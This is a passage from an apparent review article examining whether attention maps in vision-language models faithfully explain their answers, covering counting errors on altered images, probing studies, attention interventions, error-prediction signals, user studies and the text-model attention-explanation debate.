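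Even if highlighting alone improved the model's answers, that would not prove that the model had perceived the evidence the first time. Darkening the background gives the image encoder a different, less cluttered picture, so it may capture a detail it had previously missed.

### Familiar answers to altered pictures

Some errors are easier to explain because the model gives an answer that is usually true. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five commercial models from 2025 answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they were right 17% of the time and gave the expected wrong answer, usually the familiar one, 76% of the time. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly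 94% of the time.

The team examined attention in one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The final-layer heatmap for a modified Audi logo highlights all five circles, yet the model answers "4". The team shows similar heatmaps for flags, patterned grids and three-legged animals, but does not measure how often this happens.

Attention in the final layer is also poorly suited to explaining what caused an answer, because only the rest of that layer remains to turn the information attention gathers there into a count. Vo, Dang and colleagues describe the weights as those of the answer token, such as the "3" in a reply about a dog's legs. If they took the weights at the position where "3" is already part of the input, the model had produced its answer before computing them.

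*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Its dataset has 554 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and a version with a different number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most counts are small, so errors are less likely to come from difficulty with counting. Sixteen models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors, the models gave the familiar count.

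In two open models, Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the image tokens covering the counted parts received from the position that predicts the answer. Averaged across layers, each of these tokens received 35.2% more attention in Qwen3-VL-8B when the answer was right than when it was wrong, and 19.6% more in Gemma-3-4B. They conclude that models attend too little to the relevant parts when they fail.

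### Whether the findings conflict

The three studies asked different questions about attention.

| | Liu and colleagues | Vo, Dang and colleagues | Alzahrani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Reading text in images | Mostly counting in altered images | Counting in altered images |
| Models examined | Six from LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Layers | Each layer separately | Mainly the last | Average of all layers |
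| Comparison | Evidence with the rest of the image | None, only example heatmaps | Right answers with wrong answers |
| Result | Evidence gets more attention, even in wrong answers | Some wrong answers come with attention on the counted parts | Counted parts get more attention in right answers |

These results can all be true at once. Suppose a patch outside the evidence gets 1 unit of attention, while a patch inside it gets 4 units when the answer is right and 3 when it is wrong. The first comparison would show that the model favours the evidence by three to one even in its wrong answers, and the last would show that the evidence gets 33% more attention in right answers. Gemma-3-4B shows both patterns across these two studies, though on different tasks. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* found that a larger share of attention runs through the relevant region in correct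 answers, which is also consistent with this explanation.

The difference in attention between right and wrong answers does not show that too little attention causes the errors, because the answers come from different images and some images are harder than others. In *CounterCount*, models wrongly gave the familiar count for 64–67% of images with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of images with added parts. Images with missing parts may draw less attention to the marked area because there is less to see there, and this alone could produce part of the gap in attention.

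### What can go wrong after the model has looked

A model that attends to the five circles and answers "4" may have failed in at least three ways:

- **The detail was never encoded.** The image tokens represent an Audi logo, but nothing in them distinguishes five circles from four.
- **The model encoded the detail but didn't use it.** The tokens contain the difference, but it never reaches the position that generates the answer.
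- **Stored knowledge overrode the detail.** The difference reaches that position and gives "5" some support, but the knowledge that Audi logos have four circles gives "4" more.

Suppose that in the last case the image gives "5" a support of 2, while stored knowledge gives "4" a support of 3. If the car around the logo becomes harder to recognise and the support for "4" drops to 1, the model will answer "5". In the other two cases, the image gives "5" no support, so weakening the support for "4" would leave the model guessing.

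Vo, Dang and colleagues ran a similar test by removing the backgrounds from their altered pictures. The share of biased answers fell by about 41 points, from 75.7% to 35.1%, while accuracy rose by only 21 points, from 17.1% to 38.1%. Stored knowledge clearly contributed to the errors, but it was probably not the only problem, because the models often replaced the familiar answer with another wrong one.

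The familiar answer seems to come more from recognising the picture than from the words of the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal", the results barely changed. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. The gain may be small because the parts can still reveal the subject, as a feather can reveal a bird.

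Researchers often test whether a model has encoded a detail by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the detail from the model's internal vectors. Vo, Dang and colleagues trained one to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The probe was right 95.3% of the time with vectors from the image encoder and 89.1% with vectors from the last layer of the language model. The model itself scored 49.7%, about the same as guessing, and answered "4" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals.

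They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The gap between probe and model is striking, but overriding may not fully explain it. An image editor added the fifth leg, so the probe may have learned to recognise traces of editing as well as legs. The model also scored only 65.5% at distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, while a probe reached 99.4%. No stored fact favours four rectangles, so this model often fails to use the number its encoder detects even when there is nothing to override it.

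### Separating missing evidence from unused evidence

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common each kind of failure is. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs and gave them a list of possible answers. Their probe, VELens, applies the language model's output layer to the image tokens inside the object's box, which ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly each token supports it. If the object is yellow, the probe calculates what fraction of the words for other colours rank below "yellow", then combines these fractions across layers. The ranking depends only on the image, because image tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it.

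The table compares VELens with a probe that uses attention weights. The attention probe measures how much the object's name, or a candidate answer such as "yellow", attends to the object's region. These words are in the question, whereas a typical attention map uses the position that generates the answer. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

| What the probe must detect | VELens, LLaVA | Attention, LLaVA | VELens, Qwen | Attention, Qwen |
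|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's region | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Its colour | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Its material | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Its shape | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

Attention predicts the object's location better than the content of the image tokens does, but the token content is more informative about colour, material and shape. Attention still predicts these three properties better than chance.

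The team counted an error as unused evidence if the probes detected both the object and the correct attribute. By this measure, the models had encoded the evidence but did not use it successfully in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These include cases where the evidence never reached the answer and cases where stored knowledge overrode it.

Probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each image and ran the probe again:

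share with evidence ≥ 1 − (share with no evidence detected, original) / (share with no evidence detected, noisy)

For LLaVA, the probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of errors, and the lower bound on the share of errors with evidence present was 77.5%. This bound assumes that when the evidence is truly missing, the probe detects none at least as often as it does in the noisy images. The bound implies that this rate was about 69% in the noisy images, so errors with missing evidence can make up at most 0.156 / 0.693, or 22.5%, of the total. For Qwen, the lower bound was 61.0%.

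That assumption could fail. An image token that represents a traffic light may support "red" simply because traffic lights are often red. Noise weakens this association by making the object harder to recognise, but in an ordinary error the association remains and can cause the probe to err. The noisy images would then make the probe look more reliable than it is, and the bound would be too high.

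The labels can also make a reasonable answer count as an error. To shorten the list of answers, the team grouped beige with white and octagonal with triangular, so a model that calls a beige sofa "brown" is marked wrong. The probe learned from the same labels, so it may find evidence for "white", and the error would then count as a case of unused evidence.

### Failing to recognise and failing to know

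Some questions require knowledge that the image does not contain, such as where a moth is native. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sorted four open VLMs' errors on such questions by asking the models follow-up questions. They used 6,979 image-question pairs about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals.

They first checked whether the model recognised the subject of the picture. It had to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture showed the correct person or thing, and "no" to three randomly chosen alternatives. For example, when one model wrongly placed a palace in Beijing, this check showed that it had mistaken the Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City. If the model recognised the subject but gave a wrong answer, the team repeated the question with the subject's name in it. A correct answer then meant that the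 model knew the fact but had not retrieved it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggested that it didn't know the fact.

Missing facts were usually the largest category, at 51–64% of all cases for plants and animals and about 37% for the other subjects. In another 13–21%, the model retrieved the facts only after seeing the name. In these cases, stored knowledge had too little influence on the answer, the reverse of the Audi example.

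The recognition check may be too easy. A model might be able to tell a moth from three randomly chosen insects but not from a closely related species. Some errors in the missing-fact category may therefore be recognition failures.

The researchers also trained probes to predict each outcome before the model began to answer. The table gives average scores for linear probes. The score summarises the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right as it finds more of the positive cases, and a perfect score is 100.

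| What the probe must predict | Image-token vectors | Vectors of the last eight prompt tokens | Attention weights | Reported chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| Whether poor image quality prevented recognition | 97.0 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 31.4 |
| Whether the answer is right, given recognition | 36.0 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 29.6 |
| Whether naming the subject corrects the answer | 33.2 | 52.3 | 44.9 | 49.8 |

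Attention was never the best signal. Its low scores do not count against attention maps of the image, however, because those maps use different weights. The weights tested here run from the last eight tokens of the prompt to a window of only four tokens. The probe that scored 97.0 may simply have detected the blur, noise and compression that the team added to produce the poor-quality images.

### Raising attention to the evidence

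If a model fails because it attends too little to evidence it has encoded, increasing that attention should correct the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by adding log *α* to the attention scores of the counted parts before softmax, which multiplies their exponentials by *α*. In the four-region example, setting *α* to 3 for region 2 raises its weight from 0.22 to 0.46. The researchers applied the change to the 5–10% of heads that located the counted parts best, and in some versions also hid the rest of the image from those heads.

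Accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models, which is small compared with the 42-point accuracy gap between normal and altered images. The figure is also optimistic, because the team tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. The result shows that some errors depend on attention, but it gives little reason to think that weak attention explains most of them. Changing more heads might have had a larger effect.

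Veikherman and colleagues intervened more broadly by increasing attention from every text token to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probes had found evidence and 12% of those in which the probes had found none. In one case, the answer changed from "wood" to the correct "glass". The higher rate for errors with detected evidence supports the distinction between missing and unused evidence. But about three quarters of those errors remained, even though the model was attending more to the right place.

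### Attending to a detail and perceiving it

Liu and colleagues treat attention to the evidence as a sign that the model has perceived it, and *SPD-Faith Bench* relies on the same inference. The attention mechanism does not justify this inference, because a token's key vector helps determine its weight, but the attention head passes on the token's value vector, which can carry different information. For example, the key may mark a patch as part of a logo, giving it a weight of 0.61, while the value carries the brand but not the number of circles. Raising the weight to 0.9 would then only pass on more information about the brand.

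Models seem to count better when they locate each part separately than when they attend to the region as a whole. Vo, Dang and colleagues tested two Molmo models that can point to each object they count by outputting its coordinates. When the models did this on the altered animals, they counted the legs correctly 83% and 90% of the time, compared with 46% and 49% over all attempts. The researchers did not control when the models pointed, so the models may have done so more often on easier images.

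Vo, Dang and colleagues also combine their heatmaps with the results of the leg-counting probe to argue that VLMs see the correct information but ignore it. However, the heatmaps come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the probe results from LLaVA-OneVision-S, so neither model has been shown to produce both results. A more direct test would use one model and one kind of error, such as the miscounted Audi logo. Researchers could train a probe on only the information that attention heads pass from the logo to the position that generates the answer. If this probe could distinguish five circles from four, the model had received the detail and failed to use it. If it couldn't, but a probe trained on the image tokens could, the model had probably attended to the circles without extracting their number.

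## Whether attention maps help programs and people spot wrong answers

A program that monitors a VLM could use attention maps to decide which answers to hold back, and a person could use them to decide which answers to trust. Both uses require right and wrong answers to have different maps. Many people believe that sharp maps accompany right answers. If someone asks "Is there a dog?" and the model attends closely to the dog, the answer seems reliable, while attention scattered over the background suggests a guess. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, call this the attention-confidence assumption. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) interprets widely spread attention as "diffuse and uncertain visual grounding".

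The assumption is stronger than the claim that attention affects the answer, because a model can use a patch and still misinterpret it.

### Measuring how sharp a map is

Mann and colleagues tested the assumption in two papers from May and June 2026. The papers report largely the same experiments, so they count as one study. They used three open models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B). For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and all answer tokens, rescaled the result to sum to 1, and described its shape with two numbers.

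Spatial entropy measures how widely the attention spreads. If *mₛ* is the share of attention on patch *s*, then

*H* = −Σₛ *mₛ* log *mₛ*

The entropy is 0 when one patch has all the attention and highest when every patch has the same amount. The four-region example, with weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, has an entropy of about 1.05, while four equal weights give 1.39. For LLaVA's 576 patches, the maximum is 6.36.

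The cluster count measures how fragmented the map is. Mann and colleagues kept only the patches with the top 30% of the attention, counted the groups of patches that touch along an edge, and subtracted 1. A map with one bright spot scores 0, and a map with three separate spots scores 2.

They compared cluster count and entropy with correctness on 3,090 questions: 2,000 about counting and spatial relations, 1,000 yes/no questions from the POPE benchmark about whether an object is in the picture, and 90 open-ended questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for cluster count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even a correlation of −0.047 would mean that entropy accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

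### What a trained classifier can find

A correlation can miss more complicated patterns. For example, maps of medium sharpness might be the most reliable, or sharpness might matter in only some layers. Mann and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 11 features of the maps, with right and wrong answers labelled. It correctly predicted whether an answer was right 52–55% of the time. They describe this as close to chance, which is true if right and wrong answers were equally common in the test.

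AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a method scores three right answers at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers at 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

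The table shows how well different signals predicted correctness on POPE. A hidden state is the vector that one layer passes to the next.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the hidden state of one layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

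For LLaVA, Mann and colleagues also trained a larger probe on the complete attention maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but in a pattern across positions and layers that nobody could read from a heatmap. The score may understate how much information there is, because the benchmark's 1,000 questions are few for training a probe with so many inputs. But the maps also partly reveal what the question is about, so the probe may have learned which objects are hard to detect.

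The scores above 0.95 come from one benchmark and two of the three models. On VQA-v2 and TextVQA, the hidden-state probes scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the model's own confidence did better in three of the six comparisons. On VQA-v2, confidence scored higher than the probe for PaliGemma (0.892 against 0.795) but lower for LLaVA (0.559 against 0.745). A developer would therefore have to test both signals on their own model and task.

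### Sharp maps with wrong answers, scattered maps with right ones

Mann and colleagues also examined a sample of 100 errors that LLaVA made on POPE. About 15% had what they considered a perfect map, with low entropy and one compact spot on the relevant object. In one case, the model attended only to a chair and answered "No" to "Is there a chair?" Among correct answers, about 22% had scattered maps, with an entropy above 4.5. An entropy of 4.5 is equivalent to equal attention on 90 of LLaVA's patches. Most of these questions were about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", where the evidence is spread across the picture.

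An attention map's shape doesn't help identify wrong answers if that shape is equally common among right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 700 right and 300 wrong answers, and 22% of each group have scattered maps. Then 154 right answers and 66 wrong ones have scattered maps, so 70% of the answers with scattered maps are right, the same share as among all 1,000 answers.

The two percentages from the case study do not establish this balance alone, because they describe different kinds of map. It would help to know how many correct answers had perfect maps and how many errors had scattered ones. Mann and colleagues attribute the zero correlation to the mix of questions, since a sharp map suits a question about a chair, while a broad one suits a question about the weather. But the mix of questions can't be the whole explanation, because the shape of the map was also no better than chance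 on POPE, which contains only questions about whether objects are present.

Mann and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a dog on a surfboard. Asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", PaliGemma answers "No", although the dog has a red collar. The attention map has a single cluster and an entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset. When they converted the hidden states of successive layers into words, support for "Yes" grew up to layer 10 but was lost by layer 14. The hidden-state probe correctly marked the answer as unreliable.

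An entropy of 0.321 is so low that a single patch must have at least 90% of the attention. Such a map might reflect close attention to part of the dog, but an attention sink would produce the same number. Very low entropy is therefore ambiguous, regardless of whether the answer is right.

A counting example has the opposite problem: the map seems to contain the correct answer, but the model gets it wrong. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's map has three separate spots, one for each player, but the model answers "Four" with a probability of 92%.

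### How far the result extends

All three models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and attention and correctness might be more closely related in larger models. Mann and colleagues also averaged the maps over heads, but partly made up for this by repeating the analysis with only the heads that contributed most to the answer. Features of these heads explained less than 1% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8% for PaliGemma, so selecting heads may help somewhat in some models.

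Studies of false details in generated text give slightly more support to the assumption. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) compared words for real objects with words for objects missing from the picture, using the models Shikra and MiniGPT-4. Words for real objects drew more attention to the image in every layer. Their attention was also slightly less spread out on average, but the entropy differences were so small that the researchers had to multiply them by a thousand to plot them, and some layers showed the opposite pattern. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) proposes detecting invented objects by measuring how attention is spread over whole objects instead of patches. This is a reasonable change because attention spread evenly over a large dog has high entropy across patches but low entropy across objects.

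Mann and colleagues offer a reason why the maps fail in LLaVA. The model's attention narrows abruptly at layer 2, keeps nearly the same entropy for about 28 layers, and spreads out again at the end. They conclude that the later maps reflect what the model extracted early on, not what it is doing at those layers. But attention can move from one side of the picture to the other without changing the map's entropy, so constant entropy doesn't show that the map stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA's deeper layers locate the evidence better than its early ones, which suggests that its attention does move.

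The biggest limitation is that entropy and cluster counts ignore where the attention falls. The assumption is about attention to the *relevant* region, but a compact spot on an empty wall gets the same score as an equally compact spot on the dog the question asks about. User studies come closer to testing location, because people notice which part of the image a map highlights.

### What people infer from a map

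In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to predict whether a VQA model would answer a question correctly. The workers, who earned a bonus for accurate predictions, saw the image and the question, and some also saw the model's attention map. Workers without the map were right 57.18% of the time, and those with it were right 56.87% of the time.

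To find out why the maps didn't help, Ray and colleagues measured each map's relevance by its rank correlation with human attention from the VQA-HAT dataset. The workers expected a correct answer more often when the map was relevant, but average relevance was almost the same for right answers (0.32) and wrong ones (0.31). In one example, the model is asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a dump truck. The map highlights the truck, so a viewer would expect a correct answer, but the model answers "pickup." In this model, the location of attention was nearly as uninformative about correctness as its sharpness was in the VLMs.

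An earlier user study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), also found that the explanations available at the time did not help people predict when a VQA model would succeed or fail. People's predictions were better than chance, and they improved after training that familiarised people with the model.

### Maps of likely errors

Ray and colleagues proposed adding an error map, which highlights regions that the model is likely to process incorrectly. They make one as follows:

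1. Train a second network to predict whether the VQA model will fail. Its inputs are the image features, the question, the attention weights and the model's scores for the possible answers.
2. For a new question, use gradients to find the image regions that raise the predicted chance of failure.
3. Display these regions as a heatmap beside the attention map.

The training needs no extra labels, because wrong answers can already be identified from the VQA dataset. If the attention map and the error map both highlight the truck, the viewer should suspect that the model attended to the truck but misidentified it. If the error map highlights something irrelevant, the viewer has less reason to worry. The average relevance of error maps was 0.21 for right answers and 0.28 for wrong ones.

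In the user study, two groups saw error maps alongside attention maps. One group's attention maps came from the single head whose relevance best separated right answers from wrong ones. The other group's came from the second network, which Ray and colleagues had also trained to imitate human attention. In each group, five workers rated each question. The table shows how often their predictions were correct.

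| What workers saw besides the image and question | Ratings | All questions | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,300 | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 3,000 | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention map from the selected head, and error map | 2,250 | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Attention map imitating people, and error map | 3,960 | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

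The error maps helped most when the model was wrong, raising the workers' accuracy from 49.56% with an ordinary attention map to 60.42% in the better group. Part of this gain came from the workers doubting the model more, since the same group did worse when the model was right. But they also became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Without maps, workers expected the model to succeed on 64% of the questions it got right and 51% of those it got wrong, a gap of 13 points. With the selected head and the error map, they expected success on 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points.

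The overall gain was about three percentage points, far less than the "expected 30%" improvement that Ray and colleagues report in their summary. The cause of the gain is also uncertain, because both groups that saw error maps also saw a new kind of attention map.

Telling people the second network's prediction may warn them of a wrong answer better than showing them a heatmap. The network predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, while workers who interpreted its heatmaps reached 60%. If the 70% figure holds for the questions in the user study, the workers would have done better by following the network's predictions.

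Ray and colleagues say they aimed for maps that help people, whether or not the maps are faithful. They illustrate the difference with a fake map that shows a blob in the centre of the image when the second network predicts success and random noise when it predicts failure. Their automatic measure of helpfulness rewards maps that are more relevant for right answers than for wrong ones. The fake map scored 14.51 on this measure, while the best real attention map scored 3.87. The fake map could help a user catch errors, although it contains no information about which regions the model used.

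### User studies with vision-language models

Recent user studies have tested written explanations and the appeal of heatmaps, but not whether a VLM's heatmap helps people catch the model's errors. In *Saliency-R1* (2026), 12 volunteers rated the heatmaps for 10 VQA examples from 1 to 5, based on whether each map was coherent and fitted the question, the reasoning and the answer. A model trained to produce better maps scored 4.5 on average, compared with 3.6 for the original. These ratings measure plausibility, so a map that highlights the truck could score 5 when the model's answer is "pickup".

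He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested whether people could spot errors from written explanations. Like a blind person asking about a photograph, participants could not see the image. They judged whether the VLM's answer was correct from the question, the answer and its explanation. One explanation uses a clock on a building and shadows that suggest a high sun as evidence that a photograph shows noon. It sounds convincing, but the correct answer is "afternoon".

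Some participants also saw one or both of two quality scores. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions about its details, looks at the image and answers them. The score is the share of details it confirms. For contrastiveness, another model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each possible answer:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

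The noon explanation supports "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also supports "afternoon" with 0.72, because it never mentions the time on the clock. Its contrastiveness is therefore only 0.57. GPT-4o confirmed half of the details, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The product of the two scores is about 0.29.

He and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with 30 participants per dataset in each condition. On A-OKVQA, showing the product raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone, and reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points. The real scores also did better than random scores, which served as a control. Labeling the number "AI confidence" instead of naming what it measured made little difference, which suggests that participants responded to the number itself. These results leave out "unsure"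 responses, so part of the gain could come from people declining to judge harder cases.

The benefit comes from a second model that inspects the image. A second network also provided the warning behind Ray and colleagues' error maps. In both studies, people did better with an outside assessment of the answer than with the original model's justification alone.

### Comparing maps with human gaze

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes how Das, Agrawal and colleagues created VQA-HAT. They showed workers a blurred image with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen only the parts that someone would need to answer the question. VQA-HAT therefore records deliberate choices, not eye movements. Other people scored 78.7% when they saw the partly sharpened images, close to the 80.0% scored with the original photographs.

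The table shows how well different maps matched the human ones.

| Map compared with a human map | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.62 |
| Prediction of where people look without a question | 0.50 |
| The same central blob for every image | 0.46 |
| Best map from a VQA model | 0.26 |

The central blob does well because people tend to photograph and ask about things in the middle of a picture. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated with the blob, the correlation with the remaining human maps fell to 0.11 for the best VQA model and to −0.06 for the prediction made without a question.

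*GLIMPSE* (2025) still uses VQA-HAT to evaluate heatmaps from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Other studies use real eye tracking. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues recorded the gaze of 49 people as they described 200 images or said what a person in the image was paying attention to. The researchers compared this gaze with attention in four captioning models they trained on the same data. Models that generated text with an LSTM, an older design, reached 81–89% of the agreement found between two people, while those that used a transformer reached 47–74%.

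But the maps that matched people best were blurry and hardly changed between the two tasks. The LSTM models' maps for the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for human gaze. A model can match people well by spreading its attention over the places they usually look, without adapting to the task as people do.

Larger models can adapt to the task, at least when they name locations in words. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 to list the points they would examine in 4,887 scenes, either to find an object or to remember the scene. When the object was present, Qwen's search points correlated at 0.73 with the gaze of people searching for it, but only at 0.15 with the gaze of people trying to remember the scene. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, so the model must have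 used some knowledge of where such objects usually are.

Maps made from the models' attention weights showed the same pattern but matched human gaze less well. Zhang chose the layers for these maps by how well they matched human gaze on 54 other images, so some of the agreement results from that choice. Zhang warns that similar behaviour does not imply a similar mechanism.

Agreement with people measures a map's plausibility because it compares the map with what a person would need to see, regardless of what the model used. In Das and colleagues' study, the central blob matched human attention better than any VQA model's map, even though the blob is identical for every model and question. Ray and colleagues' imitation of human attention raised the average relevance of the maps from about 0.3 to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, although the VQA model produced its answers in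 the same way as before. A faithful map can also match human attention poorly, for example if a model recognises a rainy day from the grey tone of the whole picture while people look at the umbrellas.

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) covers about a third of each image with a black window, in one of three positions, and measures how much people's and models' descriptions change. This way of comparing people and models reveals more about faithfulness because it tests which regions each description depends on. It requires neither an attention map nor an eye tracker.

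## Which attention weights the answer depends on

Covering part of a picture can show that an answer depended on that part, but not which attention weights carried the information. To find that out, researchers keep the input the same and change the attention weights. They first did this with text-only models, and the dispute that followed still affects how people interpret attention maps of images.

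### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then took a weighted sum of these vectors, much as MCB did with image regions. The models classified texts, answered questions about a passage, or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

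To check the first requirement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's *τ*:

*τ* = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

On film reviews, the average *τ* between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means the two rankings ordered just over two thirds of pairs the same way. Random rankings would agree on half. On questions about news articles, *τ* was only 0.20. On nearly every dataset, the gradient and deletion rankings agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention.

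In a simpler model that processed each word by itself, *τ* for film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the BiLSTM lowers *τ*, because the vector it produces for one word can contain information from the whole text. A large weight on the vector for "waste" doesn't mean the model used only that word. The same caution applies to VLMs, whose image encoders process all the patches together, so an image token can carry information from elsewhere in the picture.

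To check the second requirement, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling changed this probability by a median of 0.006.

They also had a program search for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets that do not overlap. For many texts, the program found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

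Suppose the BiLSTM has spread information about a review's tone across its words, so that the vectors of four words support "negative" with strengths of 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1. Any attention weights that sum to 1 then give a total between 3.9 and 4.1, so the prediction hardly depends on the attention map.

Predictions depended more on the attention weights when a few words decided the answer. Certain terms in a hospital record strongly indicate diabetes, and when Jain and Wallace altered the weights on such records, the positive predictions changed.

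### What the trained weights contain

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlation but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and had searched separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding a second does not make the first false.

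Some altered attention weights are also less strange than they look. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) repeats an example in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. The altered weights move to a word irrelevant to the question, yet the answer barely changes. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in the published question-answering examples, the altered weights fall on another occurrence of the correct word. A model that answers "garden" can get the word from either sentence.

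Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own. In one, they trained the models with equal weights for all words to see whether attention helped. They scored the results with F1, which combines how many positive cases a model finds with how many of its positive predictions are right. For diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but for two sets of news texts it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the news texts from the debate because an attention map cannot explain much if the model does equally well without it.

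Fukui and colleagues also built a VQA network with plain concatenation, and attention made almost no difference to its accuracy. Its attention maps would therefore also be a poor basis for explaining its answers.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also measured how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it, by training eight copies of each model from different random starting values. The copies had similar maps on short sentences, but their maps differed a lot on records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different maps that Jain and Wallace found for these records less surprising.

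The best evidence that attention weights are meaningful came from a test by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They took the weights that the BiLSTM had assigned to the words in each text and fixed them in a simpler network that processes every word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores with weights from four sources, the last of which is a model they trained to have misleading attention.

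| Task | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the BiLSTM | Weights from the misleading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights always did better than equal weights and those the simple network learned on its own, so they evidently contain information about which words matter for the task. This result applies to the weights as a whole and does not show that a particular map explains a particular prediction.

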